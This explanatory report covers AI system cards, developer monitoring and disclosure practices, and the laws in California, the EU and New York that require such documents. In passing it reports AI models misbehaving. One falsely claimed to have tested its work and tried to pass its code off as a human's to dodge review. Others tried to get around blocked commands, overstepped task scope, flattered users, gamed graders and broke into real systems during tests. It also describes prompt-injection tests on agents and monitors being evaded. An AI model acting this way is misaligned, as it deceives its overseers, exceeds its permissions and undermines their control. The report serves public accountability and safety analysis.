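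Anthropic's June card instead gives examples of internal use. In four, Mythos 5 did useful work, such as translating prompts for safety tests, and in five it fell short of a human researcher. In one of those five, the model reported testing its work from end to end when it hadn't. In another, it tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. Such examples give a manager a better idea of what to look out for than a percentage does, but they don't show how common the problems are.

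### Monitoring depends on the interface

OpenAI also monitors customers' use of Astra for misaligned behaviour, such as deleting files that the user wanted to keep. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions. How much it can do about a problem depends on how the customer accesses the model, which OpenAI explains in unusual detail.

| Interface | What the misalignment monitor can do |
|---|---|
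| ChatGPT and Codex | Pause or end a conversation, which the user can sometimes review and resume |
| Responses API with a persistent connection or stored reasoning | Pause or end a conversation, which the user can't resume |
| Responses API with neither | Send alerts about single requests, but not pause the conversation automatically |
| Chat Completions API | Nothing, because OpenAI doesn't use the monitor there |

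OpenAI leaves the Chat Completions API out of its misalignment monitoring because Astra can't reason and use tools at the same time through it. A separate system that looks for dangerous biology and hacking still covers all conversations. Even where the misalignment monitor works fully, it runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

A software company building on Astra could use this table to choose an interface. It would also learn that it can attach an identifier to each of its customers, so that OpenAI can act against one abusive person without cutting off the whole product.

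### Addenda and appendices

Developers keep changing their products after they publish a card. When OpenAI releases a model closely related to an existing one, it often publishes a short supplement. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), published in December, covers GPT-5.2 and describes its safeguards as largely the same as those in the GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 cards. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) followed a week later and covers a coding model called GPT-5.2-Codex. Anyone who wants a full account of the coding model's safeguards may therefore have to read four documents.

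The addendum describes the product itself well. In the cloud, GPT-5.2-Codex runs in an isolated container with no internet access unless the user allows it, for instance to a list of chosen sites. On the user's own computer, it runs in a sandbox that by default blocks network access and limits file edits to the current project. Users can approve commands that run outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 system card* (2025), for an earlier coding model, also listed where people could use that model, including the terminal, code editors, GitHub and the ChatGPT mobile app.

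Deployment also affects how OpenAI interprets its test results. GPT-5.2-Codex resisted jailbreaks less well than the previous coding model. OpenAI considered this acceptable because it did not intend the model for general chat and would not offer it for that use. That is reasonable, but it makes the safety argument depend on a product decision, and the result would need to be reassessed if anyone did offer the model for general chat.

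OpenAI has added appendices to the original Astra card and recorded them in a dated change log. The first, added on 22 September 2026, covers two cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Keeping related models in one document makes them easier to compare, but readers still need the GPT-5.6 card for details of Sol and Luna's safeguards. OpenAI gave both models the safeguards described in that card because it judged them to be below the "Critical" level for hacking that Astra had reached.

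The document also now contains two results for GPT-5.6 Sol on what looks like the same test. In the main text, the model tried to get around a blocked command in 5% of runs. In the appendix, the figure is 7.3%, because OpenAI had slightly updated the test in the meantime. OpenAI notes the update, but a reader comparing the two figures could easily miss it.

### Dots: a new product on the same weights

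A week later, OpenAI added an appendix for dots, which are always-on agents powered by Astra. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, handles recurring work, and follows up by text message, email and Slack as well as in ChatGPT. The model is the same, but a dot works for much longer and reads far more text from strangers. Tests of short conversations with Astra could miss the risks this creates.

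OpenAI therefore tested the agents' handling of email. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 messages, of which 166 were attacks meant to make it leak private information, forward mail or redirect payments. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. Human testers did find weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked for permission, so OpenAI changed the agents' confirmation policy. It acknowledged that some known vulnerabilities remained, but considered them hard enough to exploit that it could release the product.

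Another test gave the agent a first task, then five or ten related ones, then a final one. What the agent was allowed to do often changed along the way without the user saying so explicitly. OpenAI found moderate overstepping, such as carrying information from one job into an unrelated one, in 8.6% of runs with five tasks in between and 19.7% of runs with ten. It found no severe breaches. The increase is still a concern for a product that never switches off, since a dot could easily handle hundreds of tasks and the test stopped at twelve.

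OpenAI also checked whether its cybersecurity safeguards worked as well in dots as in Codex. The safeguards blocked 92% of requests for exploit development and red teaming in both products. For high-risk activity, they blocked 87.5% in dots and 85% in Codex. This measurement is useful because developers often assume that safeguards carry over from one product to another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

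Dots got an appendix because OpenAI launched them as a new product. Readers may get much less documentation when a developer changes a model but keeps its name. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI introduced an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic (too eager to please). It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

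OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes seem to have weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and with the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead.

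By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. So within a week, ChatGPT's users had at least three configurations under the name GPT-4o: the old model, the new model, and the new model with a changed system prompt.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since its launch in May 2024, each involving new training. But it published system cards only for "big new launches", and it expected this update to be subtle. It didn't announce the update in advance, and it later admitted that its release notes had contained too little information. The rule IBM proposed for FactSheets in 2018 would have required a new version of the document for each of these updates.

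A list of changes would probably have been more useful than a new system card, which might not have prevented the problem because OpenAI had no sycophancy results to put in it. Outside researchers who knew that OpenAI had started rewarding the model for users' approval could have guessed what to test for, and users who noticed strange behaviour could have connected it to a dated version. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates in future and explain their known limitations. It also decided to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch.

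### Cards for services and chatbots

Companies that sell finished services have tried other formats. In 2022, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, introduced AI Service Cards. The first cards covered services that match faces, read identity documents and transcribe American English. Each card has four sections, covering basic concepts, intended uses and limitations, design choices, and advice on deployment. Alongside them, AWS launched a separate tool called Model Cards that lets customers document their own models.

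These cards differ most from model cards in their advice on deployment. For example, one tells customers who want to transcribe a neuroscience conference that adding scientific terms to the service's vocabulary will improve the results. AWS includes sample test results but tells customers to run their own tests and repeat them periodically. This is sensible because AWS can't know what recordings or photographs a customer will use, but it leaves much of the work to the customer. Some cards state which version they describe. *Amazon Nova Multimodal Embeddings* applies to the releases current on 28 October 2025. *Amazon Nova Act*, a card for a more recent service, says it will be updated as customers respond and the service develops.

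The first system card from the software company Red Hat covered Ask Red Hat, a chatbot for its subscribers. The company compares a model without a surrounding system to an engine on a test bench, and argues that users should be able to read a system card as they would a product label before buying. Red Hat now lists cards for seven products.

The most unusual feature of Red Hat's *AI System Card* for the chatbot is a numbered list of security and safety fixes. In August 2025, Red Hat upgraded Granite Guardian, a separate model that screens the conversation, and adjusted its thresholds. It upgraded Granite Guardian again in November. Customers can see that the safeguards changed and when, which ChatGPT users could not easily do in April 2025. But the entries are terse. "Upgrade Granite Guardian to 3.3 model" doesn't identify the fault, so the reader can't tell whether anyone got a harmful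 answer before the fix.

Researchers at Red Hat have proposed a more thorough version, the Hazard-Aware System Card, in *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025). It has three essential parts: a blueprint of the system, its models and its data; a log of known hazards, with the probability of each and the protections against it; and a record of the problems the developer has fixed. Each hazard gets an identifier, much as security flaws in ordinary software do, so that people in different organisations know they are discussing the same one.

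They illustrate the idea with an imaginary health chatbot. Users discover that they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrity wellness trends. The company records the hazard as ASH-2025-0142, makes its safety filter more sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions, and adds a line to the system prompt. It then publishes version 1.3 of the card, which lists the date, the hazard and the parts of the system that changed.

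Sidhpurwala and colleagues want software to generate most of the card while engineers build the system, partly to save work and partly so that other programs can read it. A customer's software could then block the installation of a system whose card listed a hazard without a remedy. Such cards would be easier to keep current than long PDFs, but someone would still have to notice a hazard and decide how to describe it.

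The proposal has other weaknesses. No central body would issue identifiers, so each company would assign its own, which Sidhpurwala and colleagues admit could cause overlaps and confusion. They also criticise existing system cards for leaving out the infrastructure around the model. For an assistant that searches company documents, for example, the main risk may be who can open which files. Yet their own format lets vendors omit the hosting platform and the agent's architecture if they don't want to disclose them.

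While all these documents describe a system, *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) proposes a machine-readable file of rules for a deployed agent to follow. Each rule allows an action, forbids it or requires escalation.

### How many agents have their own card?

Most companies that sell AI agents don't publish anything as detailed as the dots appendix. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat products, five worked mainly through a browser or device, and 13 automated business tasks. Only four had their own system card: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four came from companies that also develop the underlying models.

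The researchers looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing in 135 of the 240 cases. They found no results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Nine developers did publish scores showing how capable their agents were. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer argues that many companies focus on the safety of the language model and disclose little about the agent they build on it.

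The index measures disclosure rather than safety, since the researchers read public documents and did not test the agents. A company may have run good tests and kept the results private. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries but received substantive comments on only four agents. They may also have missed some documents in other languages. The count of empty fields across all topics rose from 198 out of 1,350 in the Cambridge announcement to 227 on the updated AI Agent Index website.

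Two of the agents show why a card for the underlying model isn't enough. Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity, carries out tasks on websites without stopping for approval once it has started. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to it, although outside researchers had shown that malicious web pages could give it commands. HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to build their own agents, runs on OpenAI's models. HubSpot reports that a security firm tested Breeze but doesn't publish the method or the results. Breeze agents must ask before acting by default, but customers can let them run in the background without approval. OpenAI's system cards can't cover how each customer sets up its agents, and HubSpot can't foresee every use its customers will make of them.

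### Figures from real use

Even detailed cards usually leave out how many people use a product, how often it causes harm and how well its safeguards work in practice. The error rates in the Astra card don't measure any of these, because they come from deliberately difficult conversations. OpenAI tested its monitor for dangerous biology and hacking on a mix of borderline cases from real traffic, conversations chosen by its investigators and artificial examples. OpenAI says it may restrict, suspend or ban accounts, but the section on enforcement doesn't give the number affected.

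Without such figures, readers can't estimate how much harm to expect. Suppose 500 million people each have one conversation a week. If the product gives a seriously harmful answer in one conversation in 100,000, that makes 5,000 harmful answers a week. If the rate is one in ten million, there are 50. A score of 98% on a set of difficult prompts is compatible with either rate. The weekly figure for ChatGPT in 2025 came from a blog post about a faulty update, not from a system card.

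Data on real use is missing only partly because a developer can't report it on the day of a launch. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September 2026, and the change log lists no new figures from customers' use. Some of the safeguards had also been running on GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI could have reported how they performed there.

Such figures would need careful interpretation, because a rise in detected abuse may mean that monitoring has improved. Developers could help readers interpret them by also reporting how many flagged conversations reviewers confirmed as violations, as OpenAI did in 2022, a month into the DALL·E 2 preview.

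## When must a card be published, and what does the law require?

For years, developers decided for themselves when to publish a card. In July 2023, OpenAI, Google and other companies promised the Biden administration they would publicly report the capabilities, limits and risks of their significant new models. The promise covered only models more powerful than those already on the market, and it had no legal force. Four releases in 2025 led to arguments about what developers owed the public.

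### Four late or missing cards

| Product | First available | Card published | Answer to critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February | OpenAI had tested it before release |
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April | The release was experimental |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | It was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August | An adviser said xAI had tested for dangerous capabilities |

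Deep research is an agent that searches the web and writes reports. OpenAI first offered it to subscribers on ChatGPT's most expensive plan, and published the system card three weeks later, when it extended access to cheaper plans. OpenAI wrote in the card that it had done safety tests and internal reviews before the first release, so it could presumably have published some of the results at that time.

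Google said it would publish a model card once Gemini 2.5 Pro left its experimental stage, but it published one in April 2025, two months before the general release. The dispute continued in August, when 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking commitments that AI companies had made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was honoring the commitments.

OpenAI never intended to publish a card for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model "is not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025), though OpenAI also said that it beat some of the company's existing models on certain tests, especially in programming. At first only developers could use it, through the API. A month later OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT for paying subscribers and gave all users a smaller version (TechCrunch, *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT*,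 2025).

Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised xAI for releasing Grok 4 without a card. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, answered that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published no results until six weeks after the release.

All four disputes are about whether a new product, a preview or a less capable model needs its own card. Calling a model "experimental" is the weakest excuse for not publishing one, because a public preview can do as much harm as a finished release. OpenAI's answer about GPT-4.1 is stronger, since a model less capable than one already on sale may add little danger. But readers can check that only if the developer publishes some results. A short supplement, like the one OpenAI later wrote for GPT-5.2-Codex, would have been enough.

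### What California requires

California has since made some of these cards compulsory through its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 and is the first law of its kind in the United States, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

The enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, the model's supported languages and output types, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, the developer's website, and a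 way to contact the developer. Nearly all of this would fit into the first two sections of the 2019 model card.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results of those assessments, how far outside evaluators were involved, and what else they did to follow their frontier safety frameworks. Developers can include everything in a larger document, and the law expressly accepts either a system card or a model card.

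The law uses "catastrophic" only for a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A report could therefore meet the law's requirements without discussing bias, privacy or invented facts, all of which OpenAI covered voluntarily in the GPT-4 system card.

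The duties on model weights are mostly about theft. A large developer must describe in its framework how it secures unreleased weights, but it doesn't have to disclose a model's size, architecture or training data in the transparency report. Unauthorised access to the weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, and the developer must report such an incident to the state within 15 days.

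The framework must explain how the developer chooses safeguards and reviews whether they are adequate before deployment. The law doesn't specify any tests, so a developer doesn't have to report test results with and without its safeguards.

Under this law, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party. Use by the developer's own staff doesn't trigger a public report. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. This confidential procedure would apply to Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" if the model is above the computing threshold.

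Developers may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty covers only large developers, so a smaller company that trained a frontier model and published no report would break the law without facing this fine.

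### Which releases count?

SB 53 would settle only some of the 2025 disputes. OpenAI could not avoid the law by arguing that GPT-4.1 was less capable than its best model, because the law defines "frontier" by computing power. Google's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro would be slightly stronger, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a company could describe a preview as a way of collecting feedback. That description would be hard to justify for a preview that ordinary people use for everyday work.

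A new product does not by itself trigger California's publication requirement, which applies to new or substantially modified models. OpenAI's dots, for example, are agents that run on Astra, which already had a card. If OpenAI didn't substantially modify Astra for them, California did not require the appendix OpenAI wrote, even though the agents brought new risks.

The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A company could reasonably count only changes in dangerous capabilities. Under that definition, an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic would not need a report.

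Outsiders also have trouble checking whether a model is above the threshold, because the leading developers don't disclose their computing power. OpenAI made an exception for gpt-oss, reporting that the larger model took 2.1 million hours to train on H100 chips. If each chip had constantly performed 10^15 operations per second, roughly its maximum speed for the usual kind of training arithmetic, the total would be about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the threshold. On that estimate, SB 53 would not require OpenAI to publish a card if it released the same weights today. The law would not cover a start-up that fine-tuned them and sold a chatbot either, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to exceed the threshold.

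From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify which models are covered.

### Complaints against OpenAI

California's SB 53 makes a large developer's framework binding on it. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, made the first public allegation that a developer had violated the law. The allegation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model that the company had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. According to Nolan (2026), the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage, for a model with this rating, and that OpenAI had not added them. OpenAI disputes the claim.

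OpenAI denied the breach. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, but said the extra safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, though the company said it had no definitive test for this ability. It had explained its reading of the rule in the model's system card. If that explanation amounted to a material change to the rule, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish the modified framework and its reasons within 30 days. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the original wording was clear.

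The second complaint, in September, is more directly about cards. On 28 May, OpenAI had announced a new framework meant to match its legal duties in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). The Midas Project accused the company of failing to follow it for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The framework sorts risks into cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and uses tiers from one to three (Forlini, 2026). None of the three models' system cards mentions a tier. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied, and said that its older Preparedness Framework, which the cards do apply, remains the foundation of its approach.

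OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI promises to estimate risks with tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and doesn't promise to include a tier in every card. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation, and it calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory. But it also says it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept a risk, and SB 53 requires a public summary of such assessments and their results.

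The omission probably matters little to readers for cyberattacks, because Astra's "Critical" rating corresponds closely to the description of Tier 3, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. The complaint is stronger for loss of control. A Tier 2 model can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its written reasoning. OpenAI has disclosed that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's, so readers have good reason to ask whether the company thinks Astra has reached Tier 2.

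Neither complaint is a legal finding. In February, the Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny an investigation. In August, it announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident, and on 29 September it served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). A subpoena demands information and doesn't accuse the company of breaking SB 53.

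Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's models, and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers this a mistake. The law's definition of a critical safety incident partly explains the gap, because most of it depends on death, injury or catastrophic damage. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

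Requiring companies to follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise less, since they then have fewer promises to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor by requiring companies to adopt a safety plan of their choice, change it when necessary, and not violate it or lie about it.

### Three audiences in the EU

The EU's AI Act has applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models on the market before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Act requires different documentation for different audiences.

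| Audience | What the developer provides |
|---|---|
| Regulators | Technical documentation on request, including architecture, number of parameters, training methods, data, computing power and energy use |
| Downstream deployers | Information for building on the model, including its abilities and limits, acceptable uses, architecture, number of parameters and how to integrate it |
| Public | A summary of the content used for training, on the Commission's template |

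The regulator can therefore obtain much of what Anthropic and OpenAI leave out of their cards. In principle, a company that builds on the model can too, though the act also protects trade secrets. The public is entitled to much less, and the act doesn't require a public model card or system card. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free and open licence, along with its architecture and instructions for use, are mostly exempt from the first two duties.

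The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, falls into this category. Developers of these models must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack, which in practice includes guarding the weights.

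The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Under the safety and security chapter, a developer sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report on the model's risks, its safeguards and the reasons for releasing it. The developer publishes a summary only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

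OpenAI treats this Model Report and California's transparency report as the same document under two names. Their contents overlap, but a confidential report to Brussels can't satisfy California's publication requirement. OpenAI says it publishes details of its assessments "in system cards or in other reporting". Unless it also publishes the Model Report itself, those public documents have to meet California's requirements, so the missing tiers matter.

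In the framework, OpenAI also says it will update a Model Report under the Code if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting a model's risks no longer hold, for instance after further training has changed the model's capabilities or after a serious incident. A new use or integration that materially increases the risk could also trigger an update. A product like dots could therefore require an update in Europe even if the weights stayed the same, whereas California's trigger is a change to the model.

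For its most capable models, OpenAI will decide every six months whether an update is due. It can skip one if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. With major releases only a few months apart, these exceptions could apply often.

Fines can be far higher in the EU than in California. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The act set these powers to begin on 2 August 2026. California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

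### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and the amended version on 27 March 2026. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

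The amendments brought the act close to SB 53. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* also lists a transparency report with contents similar to those in SB 53, such as the release date, supported languages and types of output. A developer that already writes a card for California should have little to add, though Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes a few important differences between the two laws.

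New York's Department of Financial Services can write detailed rules under the RAISE Act as well as enforce it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department could use this power to settle questions that California's SB 53 leaves to companies, such as when a model has changed enough to need a new report. Developers will also have to file disclosures with the state, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Under the agreement with lawmakers that Governor Hochul announced, fines were up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the amounts in the original bill.

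Illinois has since enacted its own law on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's and New York's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the New York and Illinois laws as inspired by California's SB 53, so California's interpretation of SB 53's vaguer terms may influence all three.

### Selling to the US government

The federal government has no general law on cards, but it asks for them when it buys models. On 11 December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which directs how federal agencies buy technology, issued a memorandum on language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). It implements President Trump's order that the government buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.

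Agencies must request at least four things from a vendor: an acceptable use policy, "model, system, and/or data cards", resources for users, and a way for users to report problems. The memorandum says that the cards cover all the essential information about the product and that vendors rarely produce all three kinds. An agency can therefore accept a model card even when a system card would give more information about the product.

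Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding weights and similarly sensitive data where practicable. Requests about safeguards are optional and depend on the planned use. An agency may ask about system prompts, content filters, red teaming for bias and any changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. If the vendor didn't develop the model, the agency can also ask which classifiers, prompts or fine-tuning the vendor added. Neither SB 53 nor the public part of the EU's rules would require a start-up that builds on gpt-oss to publish this information.

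The requirements cover any language model that an agency buys, including one inside another product, but not national security systems or models acquired under free, open-source licences. They applied immediately to new solicitations and orders, and agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies should add the terms to existing contracts where practicable, at the latest before extending a contract. A vendor that breaks the principles and refuses to correct the problem can lose its contract. The memorandum expires after two years unless the office extends it.

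Hickok (2026) criticised it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Its narrow purpose is another limitation. A card with extensive evidence about biological weapons might give an agency no information about political bias, and only the officials buying the product are sure to see the vendor's answers.

### What Congress could change

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so Congress could replace the state requirements with stronger or weaker ones. Anthropic has proposed a transparency framework that would require developers to publish system cards when they deploy a model and update them after substantial modifications. This is close to California's rule, and people could still dispute which modifications count as substantial.

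The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further. Developers of the most advanced models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The department could demand a model's code, training data and weights. The information would be mainly for the government, which could test the model itself instead of relying on the developer's account.

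### The rules compared

| Rule | In force | Unit | Audience | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Public, with confidential reports to the state on internal use | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 for new models | General-purpose model | Regulators, downstream deployers and, for training content, the public | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
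| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Model with systemic risk, including new integrations | AI Office, with a public summary where necessary | None of its own |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Frontier model | Public and state regulator | Up to $1 million, then $3 million, as announced |
| US procurement memorandum | 11 December 2025, for two years | Language model bought by an agency, alone or inside a product | The agency | Loss of the contract |

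## How far can readers rely on a system card?

The developer that writes a system card also chooses most of the tests, interprets the results and sells the product. California's SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the developer still decides what to test and how to describe the results. Developers' corrections to their own cards and outsiders' checks give some idea of how far to trust the cards.

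### Corrections after publication

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026 and corrected it twice that month. On 25 June, it changed the rating of misalignment risk in the executive summary from "low" to "very low", to match the section containing the assessment. For the 16 days before that, anyone who read only the two-page summary would have got the wrong rating. "Low" and "very low" are separate ratings on Anthropic's scale, and when the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low" in August, the change made the news.

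The mistake made the model look more dangerous than Anthropic believed it was, so it was almost certainly not deliberate. But the summary is probably the part of the 319-page card that most people read, and Anthropic could have caught the mistake in a few minutes by comparing the summary with the section it summarised.

Anthropic also corrected its description of BenchCAD, one of the card's tests of work with images. It had described a grading change that it had not yet made in the runs behind the published scores. The scores stayed the same, but a researcher who graded another model by the original description would have got results that weren't comparable with Anthropic's. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had corrected the effort setting at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, from "max" to "high". Customers who relied on the first version might have paid for extra reasoning that didn't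 help.

OpenAI's corrections to the GPT-6 Astra card were more substantive. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers about health, because it had misconfigured the original evaluations. The change log doesn't include the old scores or indicate whether the new ones are higher, so anyone who had already quoted the card would have to find an old copy to see how far off the original scores were.

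On 9 September, six days after publication, OpenAI had also qualified its claims about alignment, without changing the test scores. It explained which tests it had built after training the model, and how that training was related to a honeypot test, which tempts a model to misbehave. This matters because a model that has practised on similar situations may do well on the test and still behave badly elsewhere. OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

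The same revision covered what OpenAI calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or monitor it instead of just doing the task. OpenAI stressed that it had measured only the metagaming in Astra's written reasoning. It also added examples and, "to reduce confusion", removed a graph that compared metrics.

Both companies dated their corrections and explained most of them, which is much better than OpenAI's undated addition to the GPT-4 card. A developer that never corrects a card this long has probably not checked it carefully. Still, the errors suggest haste. A second person could have caught the wrong rating before publication, and OpenAI presumably knew the limits of its alignment tests at launch, since they resulted from how it had built the tests.

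By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed. Readers can't check most of the figures in the Astra card and have to trust the people who produced them, so a complaint from the person in charge of the writing deserves more weight than one from an ordinary critic, though it doesn't show that any particular figure is wrong.

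### What outside testers contribute

Anthropic's June card includes results from several outside groups, including the UK's AISI, Gray Swan and METR, a non-profit that grew out of the ARC team behind the GPT-4 tests. Outside testers don't profit from the launch, and they may know attacks that the developer doesn't, as AISI did when it got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours.

However, the developer usually decides which outside testers to invite, how long they get and which version they test, and it also writes the card. In the executive summary, Anthropic reports that METR's testing was "consistent with" its own view that Mythos 5 remained well below Anthropic's engineers at AI research. This may be a fair summary, but readers learn little from it about any doubts METR had.

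Preparing for an outside check can help a developer find problems it had missed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic had found the incidents by having an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, it found a set that the search had missed, as it explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). These transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

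Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, which found no other incidents as serious. The system card for Opus 4.6 had come out months before, so it could not have mentioned the January break-in, and even an honest card can omit incidents that the developer has not yet discovered.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic now writes its system cards as updates to its latest Risk Report, so a weakness in the report carries over to the cards. METR has reviewed several of these reports. When METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Anthropic let it read five passages that the public could not see. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research. METR published this review with an updated version that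 accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, and listed the differences between the two.

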